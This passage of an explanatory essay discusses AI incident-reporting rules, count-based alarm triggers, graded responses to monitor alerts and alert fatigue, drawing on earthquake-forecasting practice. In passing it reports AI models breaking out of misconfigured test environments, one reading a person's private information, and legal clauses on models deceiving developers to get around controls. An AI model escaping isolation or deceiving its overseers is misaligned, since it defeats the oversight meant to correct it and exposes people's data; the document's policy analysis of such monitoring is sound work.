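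Jordan's commission also recommended publishing forecasts regularly, in quiet periods as well as crises, so that people learn what the numbers mean before they need them. As of 2023, Italy sent its forecasts only to the government's advisers. Spassiani and colleagues attribute this partly to unclear rules on scientists' legal responsibility, a sensitive matter since the L'Aquila trial, in which an Italian court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter in 2012. An appeals court acquitted the scientists two years later.

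### Reporting rules when incidents recur

Governments have started to define which AI incidents developers must report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues examined whether such definitions catch the cases they should in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They wrote eight criteria, drawing on rules from health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten real cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, which means international coordination. Two qualified for a lower-level alert, and the other three warranted no international response.

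Under one criterion, assessors judge the combined severity of incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set time window. The cause can be technical, a capability of the model, or something in the context of use, and the length of the window depends on the type of cause. This criterion mattered when people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of people without their consent. Users produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have scored high enough for escalation. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping the images solved this problem, but that the case still did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm. The severity scale may therefore need as much work as the rule for grouping incidents.

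Assessors also often lack the data they need. Noticing a cause that affects several developers requires records from all of them. The misconfigured test environments of 2026 affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and none of the three could have seen the pattern in its own logs. Other patterns do not appear in developers' logs at all. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a group of Russian influence operations among the ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that pooling every developer's data would not have revealed it.

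Current laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two to 15 days to report one, depending on the type.

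California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

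According to Gomez and colleagues, as of April 2026 neither the EU act nor SB 53 had a rule for adding up related incidents, and no binding AI framework required developers to report near misses. A developer would therefore have no duty to report even a tenth near miss from the same fault. Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have met California's definition, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic did not describe the models as deceiving it. The European definition is harder to apply. In one incident, the model read a person's private information, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but Gomez and colleagues note that nobody has turned the fundamental-rights part of the definition into something developers can check in their data.

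The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause when they assess severity. AI regulators could copy this rule, but they would first have to decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Count triggers and rising use

A rule that adds up past harm doesn't necessarily forecast future harm. Suppose a regulator requires a report whenever a company has three near misses in a month. A company whose near misses occur independently, at an average of one a month, would reach three in about 8% of months. If use of its agents tripled and each session stayed as safe as before, that would rise to about 58%.

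A count of reports alone cannot distinguish a precursor from rising use. When a company grows and uses its agents more, reports can increase even if nothing has gone wrong with the agents.

Dividing the count of anomalies by exposure keeps it from rising just because exposure rises. One of DORA's triggers is an incident that affects more than 10% of a company's users, which adjusts for the company's size. Another is 100,000 affected clients, which a large company reaches more easily. Even a rate can jump because of a new detector or one shared fault, so a trigger meant to identify precursors should compare the rate with a baseline that accounts for ordinary clustering.

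Gomez and colleagues propose something close to this for harms that never stop, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on some users. They suggest responding to abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trigger that responded to any such case would always be on. No AI framework yet uses abnormal changes as a trigger, and the number of recorded AI incidents is still too small for reliable baselines.

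### A graded response

A company can plan when to use the three responses in the cost table before any alarm occurs. It recalculates the probability every day and starts a response when the probability crosses that response's threshold. The response ends on a date set at the start, unless a new calculation justifies an extension. Without such a date, somebody would have to choose to end it and risk the blame for any incident that followed.

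The clustering baseline can provide the date when human approval should expire. Human approval costs about $28,600 a day in the example, so it is worthwhile on days when the probability of a severe event is above 0.071%. After the burst of 20 flags, the baseline puts that probability at 0.15% on the first day, 0.12% on the second, 0.09% on the third, 0.08% on the fourth and 0.07% on the fifth. Human approval should therefore expire after four days, unless more flags arrive than the baseline predicts.

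A broken safeguard needs a different end point, because the risk doesn't fade with time. If a test environment's isolation has failed, the date should be a deadline for repairing and testing the isolation, and the agents should stop if that work isn't done by then.

The company can choose the order of the responses without knowing the probability or the size of the loss. In the example, removing one percent of the expected loss costs $1,000 with closer review, $5,000 with human approval, and $200,000 with pausing. Closer review should therefore come first whatever the probability is. The probability only determines whether to add human approval and then pausing.

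For expensive responses, the company could require two different signals. In an example from Grandori and Guagenti, a strong earthquake has a 2% chance of following each of two weak precursors. If the precursors are connected only through the earthquake, the chance after both is 62.5%. But a system that waits for both misses 75% of earthquakes, compared with 50% for a system that uses only one. Two flags from one monitor would raise the probability much less, because the same fault could easily produce both. A flag combined with a failed test of the network isolation would be closer to the example.

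A plan like this might have helped OpenAI on June 27. An evaluation serves no customers, so stopping it for a day is probably much less disruptive than pausing a product, and the threshold for doing so should be much lower. The staff could also have considered an intermediate step, such as cutting off the agents' network access while someone read the transcripts. A company should record both the forecast and the action it takes, because an alarm that was correct can look false if the response prevents the incident.

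### Alert burden and extreme losses

Low thresholds produce many alerts for people to read. Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and workload to become harder to balance as AI systems and their monitors grow. Too many alerts also make each review less effective. If overworked reviewers in the example prevented only $5 million of the loss instead of $20 million, the threshold for closer review would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and review would no longer be worthwhile in an average week.

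Staff who spend all their time on automated alerts may also neglect other warnings. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. False alarms can also damage credibility. In 1985, Italian authorities issued an alert in the Garfagnana region after a magnitude 4.2 earthquake, and no large earthquake followed. Grandori and Guagenti still consider such alerts defensible but warn that people stop listening if alerts come too often.

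The case for acting on weak signals is strongest when the possible loss is extreme. If a severe event cost $100 billion instead of $100 million, pausing the model would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.02% instead of 20%. The company should then pause after the burst, when the probability is 0.63%, but also in an average week, when it is 0.35%. A company that believed these numbers should keep the agents off until it has better safeguards, rather than wait for a precursor.

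The rule gives no clear answer when the probability is unknown. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts are compatible with no risk of a severe outcome, or with a risk of 0.3% per alert or more. With a loss of $100 billion, a 0.3% risk would justify a pause after every alert, while a risk of one in a million would justify none. If the agents were paused after every alert, they would hardly ever run, because there are nearly seven alerts a day.

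One compromise is to respond immediately to a short list of events. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating a case without waiting for harm if a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals a model's weights, or if a developer loses control of a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox requires notification. They consider such a rule justified only if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. Judging the second condition means estimating a probability that nobody has measured. But the list is short and its events should be rare, so mistakes would produce few false alarms.

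For other signals, money is often better spent on permanent protection than on a more sensitive alarm. Jordan's commission concluded that long-term hazard models are still the most important forecasting tools for protecting people from earthquakes, because they guide building codes. According to Anthropic, properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four of its break-ins, whether or not anyone had recognized a warning.
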